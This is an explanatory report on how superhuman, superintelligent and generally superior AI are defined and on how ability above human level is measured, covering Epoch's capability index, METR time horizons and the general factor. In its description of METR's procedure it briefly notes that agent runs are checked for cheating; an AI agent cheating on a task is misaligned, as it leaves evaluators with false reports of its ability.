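# From Superhuman AI to General Superiority Across All Disciplines

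## What superhuman, superintelligent and generally superior mean

A superhuman AI system outperforms the best humans at a stated task or set of tasks. Such systems have existed in narrow fields for decades. Computers reached definitively superhuman chess by 2005, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). A superintelligence, which is still hypothetical, would far exceed humans in virtually every intellectual field. Computer scientists and philosophers have long asked whether AI could progress from superhuman skill in narrow fields to superintelligence, and outdo the best people in law, topology and diplomacy as thoroughly as it does in chess.

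Comparing an AI system with humans requires two measurements. Margin is how far the system's performance exceeds that of the humans it is compared with, and coverage is the share of tasks or disciplines in which it exceeds theirs. The chess program Stockfish has an enormous margin, since it would easily beat the world champion in a match, but its coverage is a single board game. A stronger version still couldn't play draughts or read a sentence. General superiority means having both a large margin and near-complete coverage, so that the system performs well above the best humans in virtually every discipline. Both measurements depend on which humans form the comparison group, and much of the disagreement about what AI has already achieved comes from leaving that group unstated.

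### Basic vocabulary

In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Training sets those numbers. An algorithm runs the model on examples or practice tasks, scores the output, adjusts the numbers slightly in a direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model is trained mainly on text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models.

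An agent is, roughly, a model together with software that lets it run programs, search the web, check the results and carry on towards a goal over many steps. The word has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI stresses independence from the user, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over how it works. The difference between a model and an agent matters for any claim about ability, because the same model can fail a task when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can write and test code first.

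A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, much like an exam. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems with one another and, less often, with people.

### From ultraintelligence to superintelligence

In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (dated 1965, in a volume dated 1966), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This description covers all intellectual activities and compares the machine with even the cleverest person in each, but it specifies the margin only as "far". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) formalizes the description: a machine is superintelligent if and only if its intelligence far surpasses that of every human in every intellectual domain. A superintelligent machine must therefore be general, so a chess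 engine cannot qualify however well it plays.

Good inferred from his definition that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) instead makes self-improvement part of the definition of "ultraintelligence", which means surpassing all human intelligence and being able to improve one's own architecture. "Superintelligence" requires only the first. The paper also criticizes writers for using the two words interchangeably. It seems better to leave self-improvement out of the definition, because a system could lead in every discipline even if its owners never let it change its own design.

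Taken literally, Good's "all" sets a standard that no machine can meet. Tic-tac-toe ends in a draw whenever both sides play correctly, so no machine can far surpass a careful ten-year-old at it. In *Superintelligent*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) addresses this with five levels of performance for any single class of problems. A machine can be subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (ahead of all humans most of the time, and of most humans all of the time), strongly superhuman (ahead of all humans by a significant margin) or optimal (no better performance is possible). Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Because performance can be optimal, a machine's possible margin over humans is limited, and the limit varies by task.

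The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose word "superintelligence" has largely replaced Good's term, instead relaxed the range of fields in which a machine must surpass humans. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The definition leaves open whether this intellect is a computer, a network, cultured brain tissue or something else, and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom says they are not intellects and do much worse than one brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

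Most later writers repeat the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" allows an unspecified number of exceptions. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates the idea with an invented profile in which a superintelligence leads in 17 of 20 domains. The paper also profiles a "savant", a system far above humans in only one or a few domains, and gives a pocket calculator and a protein-folding program as examples. The chess program Stockfish also fits this description.

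The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes in full. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. The difference is like that between people and other animals, which cannot do some human intellectual work at any speed.

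These forms suit different work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching together would find it only slightly sooner than one of them alone. Collective intelligence helps when a task splits into parts that people can do in parallel. Bostrom argues that in the long run the forms can produce one another, since a sufficiently large or fast group of engineers might build a mind of higher quality. He therefore describes the forms as having the same "indirect reach" even though their "direct reach" differs.

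### Margin on a single scale

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence in *The Singularity*. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++, which he equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

This is the most demanding margin in the literature, and the hardest to test. No test gives meaningful scores to both a mouse and a great physicist, so nobody can measure the gap between them and require the same gap above the physicist. The definition also doesn't specify the range of fields in which a system must excel. For simplicity, Chalmers assumes that a single measure can assign an intelligence value to any system, though he grants that someone might deny that such a property exists. He also stipulates that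 behaviour alone counts as evidence of intelligence, which keeps disputes about machine consciousness out of the definition.

Chalmers and Bostrom disagree about speed. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a system that only gets faster does not become more intelligent. Bostrom would class a perfect computer emulation of an average person, running a thousand times faster than the original, as a speed superintelligence, while Chalmers would class it as AI but not AI+. Which classification is more useful depends on the purpose. The emulation could do a thousand years of ordinary thought in one calendar year, which is an immense advantage on problems that patient work can solve but no help on problems the person could never solve.

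### Performance and generality as a grid

Researchers at Google DeepMind put the two axes side by side. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, built a grid whose rows are levels of performance and whose columns are "narrow" and "general". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, in the usual sense AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a human. Above a bottom row for ordinary software, the levels run as follows:

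- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than 100% of humans.

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a program's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. In the narrow column, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, is rated Exceptional, as is the Go program AlphaGo. Stockfish is rated Superhuman, as is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In the general column, as of September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were rated Emerging, and the higher levels had no examples. The highest general level is called artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

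The ASI cell in Morris and colleagues' grid sets a lower bar than its name suggests. "Better than 100% of humans" sets no minimum lead, so a system that only slightly outperformed the best person in each field would count as ASI here, though not for Good, Bostrom or Chalmers. The general column means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues don't specify what percentage of these tasks a system must cover, but they expect it to be very high and probably not 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent and still bad at many things. The grid has only two columns, so it also has no place for a system that covers, say, a third of human work. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into levels, one of which is successful operation across the majority of human cognitive domains.

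Others have tried to define the top of the scale exactly. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, calls a general system superhuman if it outperforms a representative human player in at least one game, never does worse than that player in any game, and never plays below average as judged by human experts. Under this definition, a system that played poker slightly better than people and matched them in every other game would count as superhuman.

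*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses the words margin and coverage themselves, with teams of experts as the comparison group. In simplified notation, the margin in a family of tasks is

m = (A − H) / (s / √n)

where A is the average quality of the system's work, H that of the experts' work, n the number of tasks, and s the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between them. The system is superhuman in that family if m reaches a threshold such as 2, and its coverage is the fraction of families in which it gets there. (For the label "superintelligence" the paper adds further conditions, including sustained self-improvement.)

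Suppose the system leads by 1 point on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks, m equals 1 and the system fails, but with 400 tasks and the same lead, m equals 2 and it passes. The formula measures how confident one can be that a lead exists, which any sound test needs to establish, but it is little guide to the size of the lead. To judge general superiority, one would also want the raw difference.

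### An organisation as the yardstick

*From AGI to ASI*, a later Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the most demanding comparison group. It requires ASI to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo, which the report describes as superhuman in only one domain each. The report places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and notes that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many of them. It also ties both terms loosely to the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of average performance over all computable tasks.

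They make the bar concrete by describing a contest. Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For 20,000 experts, that means outdoing 200,000 person-years of work within about one year.

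A standard relative to humans needs a cut-off date, even if the choice of 2010 looks arbitrary, because better tools make people more capable and the standard rises as technology improves. At the extreme, people with unlimited time and means could match any ASI on any task by first building an ASI and then using it. Genewein and colleagues judge that a limit of ten years, starting from 2010, rules this out.

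Bostrom's refusal to call organisations superintelligent is compatible with this standard. A corporation is too uneven to be a superintelligence, since it fails at ordinary conversation, but a superintelligence can still be required to design aircraft better than a corporation does. The threshold is much higher when the comparison is with organisations rather than individuals. A system could outdo the best individual in every discipline, and so satisfy Good's definition, while a well-run institute of five thousand people still produced better vaccines. Genewein and colleagues also recognise an intermediate case, a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks but nowhere above it. No single person has such breadth, and they allow that the system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though short of their ASI.

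*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people are not fully general, since they have only some of the abilities a truly general intelligence would have. On this view, any AGI would be superintelligent from the start, which would remove the distinction between AGI and ASI. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion depends on a much stronger sense of "general" than most of the field uses. Adopting that sense would leave no word for a machine that does most human work about as well as people do.

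### "Ultrahuman" and other labels

"Ultrahuman" has no settled technical definition in AI research, and this report uses it to mean general superiority. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *The Ultrahuman*, the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin used the word in essays of 1948 and 1949 for a humanity that develops its own potential further. He preferred "ultra-" to "trans-" because he did not mean leaving humanity behind. His term describes people and does not specify a level of machine performance.

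Related terms also vary in meaning. *Hyper-intelligence*, an entry from the engineers' association IEEE, treats the term as a near-synonym of superintelligence and sets it above the collective output of the best-informed human institutions. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "hyperintelligent" more broadly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reports that her category includes both superintelligence and savant systems, which outperform humans in a restricted application but fall far below them elsewhere. The chess engine Stockfish therefore meets Schneider's definition but falls far short of IEEE's. The meaning of "superintelligence" may change too. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?*, one participant argues that if most people who study AI end up studying "weak superintelligences", insisting on the old, overwhelming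 sense of the word will only lead to tiresome conversations.

### How the comparison group changes the verdict

Four real systems show how much an AI's standing depends on which humans it is compared with. The table lists what each system covers and how it compares, within that scope, with four groups of humans.

| System | Coverage | Typical adult | Best expert | Large organisation with 2010 technology | Humans with today's AI |
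|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Far above | Far above | Level | Level |
| Stockfish | Chess | Far above | Far above | Above | Level |
| AlphaFold | Protein structures | No useful comparison | Above | Depends on the task | Level |
| Leading language model, late 2026 | Many fields, unevenly | Above in many | Above in some, below in others | Below in most | Level or below |

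A calculator has no advantage over opponents who may also use calculators. Stockfish would keep only part of its advantage against an organisation with the technology of 2010. Chess programs were already superhuman by 2005, so the organisation would use one too, and the match would be between a new program and an old one. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence better than the world's top scientists. But a big laboratory could slowly determine many individual structures by experiment, so the outcome depends on whether the task is one protein or a hundred million.

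For the language model, the typical adult is an easy standard to beat and the organisation is a hard one. On single problems, AI systems have begun to approach even the harder standard. Genewein and colleagues list, among the results of 2026, an AI-constructed proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. However, success on one problem adds almost nothing to coverage, and such a system still lacks the coverage that ASI requires.

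In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined how the choice of definition affects one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim leaves at least three decisions unstated: which humans to compare against, which tasks to use, and what conditions of access and effort to set. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on a psychological ability profile or on the efficiency of learning new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic ones without data on how far AI had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another judge might mark some of them differently, but it is hard to dispute that the same evidence can yield opposite answers.

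People who use AI are the hardest group to compare AI systems against, because they improve as the systems do. Morris and colleagues leave open whether a benchmark should let its human participants use AI tools, and suggest that it depends on the task. For example, it makes sense to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern assistance features, since that is who would otherwise be driving.

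People can also change simply because a superhuman system exists. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman Go program to estimate the quality of each decision. After such programs appeared, players made significantly better decisions and more often played moves nobody had tried before. Since a program did the grading, some of the measured gain may reflect players' moves becoming more like the program's. Even so, a program had to play better in 2021 than in 2015 to surpass the best human player.

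Genewein and colleagues consider building this moving opponent into the definition. A system would then count as ASI once it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition and set it aside. It might be much harder to meet than the contest with the experts of 2010, if people working with AI can keep adding something long after the AI has passed them. They also find the name misleading, since even a system that gained nothing from human thought would need people to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

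## How ability above the human level is measured

Most comparisons between AI systems and people use benchmarks, which have a maximum score. Once a system reaches that score, the benchmark can't measure further improvement. It can show that the system is at least as good as the best humans, but not how much better it is. Researchers try to address this by combining easy and hard tests into one scale, or by rating tasks according to how long people need to complete them. Both methods become less reliable as systems move further above the human level.

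### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By Epoch AI's count, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. No model has to take them all, because different models take overlapping sets of tests. Suppose model A has taken an easy test and a medium one, and model B has taken the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show which model is stronger. That makes it possible to estimate how much harder the hard test is than the easy one, even though neither model has taken both. Epoch estimates the abilities of all the models and the difficulties of all the tests at once, choosing the values that best explain all the scores.

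The fit assumes that ability and score are related by a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here P is the expected score, C the model's ability, D the test's difficulty and a the slope, which is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and an illustrative slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 73%, one at 170 would score 88% and one at 200 would score 99%. Raising ability from 200 to 210 would add less than half a percentage point, which is less than one question on a 100-question test. A steeper slope separates models better near the test's own difficulty, but scores then approach 100% at a lower ability.

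Epoch's index has no maximum score, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. A highly specialised system can score low despite being excellent in its field, so the score depends more on breadth than on how far a system excels in any one subject. Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which would inflate its score.

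FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly models can approach the top of a test's scale. When its most difficult part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Later models can beat that score by at most 2.4 points, however much better they are. A harder test would extend the scale, but somebody has to write it and know the answers.

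### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, timed on human experts, at which the model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.
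2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
3. It runs the model on each task six times as an agent, with tools and a limit on time and text, and then checks the runs for cheating.
4. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
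5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

The probability of success is P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log h − log t))), where t is the human time, h is the horizon and a is the slope. This is Epoch's equation again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. For a model with a two-hour horizon and an illustrative slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length, the curve gives 65% success on one-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks. The same model's 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

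The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete, not how long it can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems done in a row don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR wants long tasks whose later steps depend on the earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system.

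METR's first results, in March 2025, put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and showed that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Horizons then grew faster. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

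The interval is that wide because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes, and a model that completes nearly all the tasks leaves few data points to show where it would start to fail. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

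The human times also have problems. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR had about three successful attempts per task, from people it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid by the hour. The participants also knew little about the projects they were working on. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the participants. A five-hour task might therefore take one hour for somebody who knows the project.

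One reply is that such errors stretch or shrink all the horizons by the same factor and leave the growth rate intact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the spread between people, however, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reply therefore mostly holds, but the reanalysis couldn't test one form of Witkin's objection. The growth rate would also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, or if real specialists would speed up long tasks more than short ones.

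### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published new estimates based on a set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones fairly well, since a horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every 3.6 months would be about 46 hours by September.

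The new estimates are less firmly grounded than the old ones, though, because most of the human times in the new collection were estimated rather than measured. Cost is an obvious reason. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid for its earlier tasks, having three people each spend a 160-hour month on one task would cost $24,000 to $48,000 before bonuses, and some of them would fail. Time is another reason, since a laboratory can release several models while people are still working on a task that takes months.

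METR also added tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff graded the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that none of the designs were useful to the staff. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to estimate a reliable growth rate.

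### How far the trend holds outside software

METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with time horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a week-long horizon in programming may therefore have a horizon of minutes in another kind of office work. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored by automated tests.

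Evidence that progress has sped up also comes mostly from a few subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. It found none on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, in which models work without external tools, but it had only about a year of data from before the speed-up for comparison. Models are also harder to train on tasks whose answers are hard to check, so progress on those tasks may be slower as well as harder to measure.

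Figures from inside AI companies suggest that everyday work is harder for AI than benchmarks are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at 80% success. On tasks from actual use, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while METR horizons estimated from each model's ECI score were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Critics replied that the ECI might be a poor basis for such estimates and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If the companies timed their tasks on employees who knew the project, much of the gap could also come from the kind of speed advantage that METR measured for its own engineers, which was 5- to 18-fold.

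Two models can also score alike on an index and differ in practice. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the ECI, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch gave six models tasks drawn from its own research, Astra averaged 65% of the marks, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks.

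### Human reference levels

The ECI ranks models against one another and doesn't show where people stand. A modified version, fitted in August 2026, adds nine human groups as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts in the relevant field. A single scale doesn't fit both people and models well, because most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles and do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. The modified version therefore rates every test-taker on four abilities, which it weights differently for each benchmark.

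| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as repairing real software | About level with skilled generalists |
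| Older question answering | Reading and general knowledge tests from before 2024 | Unknown, as no leading model has taken them |

The best models outscore experts on science tests, but a higher score does not necessarily mean a model is a better scientist. On a chemistry test, people with doctorates in the subject scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, experts scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. Every model since 2023 ranks above the human groups in science, yet no 2023 model was a better scientist than a committee of experts. These tests mostly measure whether someone knows a little about everything in a field, and software trained on most of the literature should do well on them.

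The placement of the human groups is also uncertain. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the calculation produced a single set of abilities only with extra assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even with these assumptions, four out of ten runs placed the groups differently. In those runs, the models were close to surpassing every human group on agentic tasks but were still below the average adult in fluid intelligence.

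*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) bases its measure on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities instead of on existing benchmarks. The theory sorts these abilities into broad groups based on a century of psychological testing. The paper's AGI score gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and a total of 100 means matching a well-educated adult in all of them. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but none for storing new long-term memories.

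This score measures how many human abilities a system covers, but doesn't measure how far it exceeds human level in any of them. A system that could outdo every living mathematician would get ten points for mathematics, the same as GPT-5. A score of 100% would be good evidence of AGI, but the scale can't measure ability beyond that.

### Whether the units mean anything

A scale has equal intervals if a step of one unit always represents the same amount of the thing it measures, as a degree Celsius does. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. If one pupil gets six answers out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that she is 50% better. Test scores rank pupils but don't measure how much they differ in ability.

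Epoch AI maintains that its scale is linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the spacing comes from the choice of curve. Under the logistic curve, a model that scores 50% on some test is one unit above a model that scores 27% and two units below one that scores 88%. Other S-shaped curves fit benchmark scores about equally well and would space the same models differently. If every test had the same slope, the units would have a real meaning as equal steps in the log-odds of answering correctly. Even then, they would measure success on benchmark questions, which could still be unevenly related to mathematical or scientific ability.

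Time horizons look safer because time has a true zero, but treating capability as proportional to the horizon leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute increase would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings, the increase is about 1.3, compared with roughly eight from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5. The same data can therefore be read as an explosion or as steady progress, depending on whether capability is measured in minutes or in doublings.

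Lewis prefers to count in doublings, because the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder. A times-table question might take a second and a doctoral exam question several weeks of study, yet few would say the doctoral student is a million times better at mathematics than a child. This seems right, but doublings aren't equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. For AI, going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

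The tests also change along with the models. Growth in both the ECI and the time horizons appears to speed up in 2024, about when developers introduced models trained to reason step by step. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared at the same time, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Lewis suggests this could explain some or all of the apparent speed-up. METR's collection has a similar break between very short tasks and longer ones. Such a break can cause better results to lower a model's estimated horizon. When someone edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed all the short tasks it had failed, its estimated horizon fell by about 25% because the fitted curve became steeper.

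Many claims about "fast" progress don't depend on equal intervals, so the objection doesn't affect them. For example, the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath rose from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, and models now complete software tasks many times longer than those they could complete in early 2025. It is also legitimate to say that one developer's model is three months behind another's, since that requires only a ranking and dates. The objection does undermine claims that AI in general has become twice as capable, or that its capability is growing exponentially.

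*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in early November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison uses ECI points, so the estimate depends on the assumption that those points are equal in size.

In judging general superiority, a system's rank matters more than its margin. Counting the disciplines in which it leads requires knowing whether it beats the best people in each, and an ordinary ranking can establish that. The margin is better stated in the work's own units, such as games won, errors per thousand cases or weeks saved.

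### Grading work that no human can do

Examiners can often check an answer that no person could have produced, even without a model answer to compare it with, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and confirm that they are the factors of a given number, even if finding those factors took a year.

Proof checkers apply the same idea to mathematics. A human or AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The program can check a proof even if it is thousands of pages long and uses ideas that no mathematician has seen. People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what they meant to ask, but this takes far less skill than finding the proof. A checker gives only a pass or a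 fail, so the comparison with humans comes from the history of the problem. If an AI proves a statement that specialists tried and failed to prove for fifty years, that is evidence that its ability is above theirs, at least on that problem.

In head-to-head contests the rules decide who wins, so the organisers don't need to understand the moves. Chess players' results yield Elo ratings, and the chance that player A beats player B, leaving draws aside, is

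P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

where S_A and S_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. These intervals are real in a way that the ECI's are not, because a given lead means the same odds against any opponent. Contests still have a ceiling of a sort. The strongest chess programs draw almost endlessly from the normal starting position, so organisers have them begin from unbalanced positions in order to tell them apart. Lewis also points out that a program can dominate people largely by never making a clear mistake, and that winning every game against them doesn't make it infinitely better at chess.

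Most work isn't a contest, so the remaining test is whether the result does what it should. A trial can show whether a vaccine protects people, and a laboratory can determine a protein's structure and compare it with the predicted one. These tests don't depend on a human's judgment of the work, so they can be used at any level of ability. But results can be slow to arrive, and luck affects them, so a small lead over human experts may take hundreds of cases to confirm. That takes an afternoon if the cases are short programs but could take decades if they are clinical trials or economic policies.

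Some disciplines have no formal check, no opponent and no clear outcome. Evaluators rely on expert judges to assess philosophical arguments or the choice of a research direction, as METR did with its evaluation-design task. Judges can recognise work somewhat better than their own, particularly if the system explains it step by step. But if they reject a design, they may have seen a flaw or missed its point, and the grade alone doesn't show which. In these fields, an AI system could be well ahead of the best people for some time before anyone could confirm it.

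## Whether abilities in different fields rise together

If skill in mathematics, law and medicine came from one underlying ability, a system that overtook people in one field would probably soon overtake them in the others, including those where nobody can grade the work well. Developers would have to work on each field separately if the skills were unrelated. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether human abilities have a common source, and AI researchers have borrowed their statistical methods. Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others, and the correlation is stronger than the one between people's scores on different tests. The reasons are much less clear, and the correlation is almost no evidence of how models compare with humans.

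### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single general ability, g, contributes to all of them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews the evidence since then. The pattern recurs across populations and kinds of test, g predicts job performance and educational attainment, and the versions of g that researchers calculate from different sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores line up perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

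A common way to find a general factor is principal component analysis. Researchers rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most among test-takers. If this component accounts for most of the variation, one number per test-taker is nearly enough to reproduce all the scores. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first.

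Three tests make the arithmetic simple. After rescaling, each has a variance of 1 (variance is the usual measure of how widely scores spread), so the total is 3. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the first component weights them equally and has a variance of 1 + 2r. At r = 0.8 that is 2.6, or 87% of the total. At r = 0.4 it is 1.8, or 60%. Even three unrelated tests would give 33%, since the first component can never account for less than an equal share. For k tests that all correlate at r, the share is

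(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

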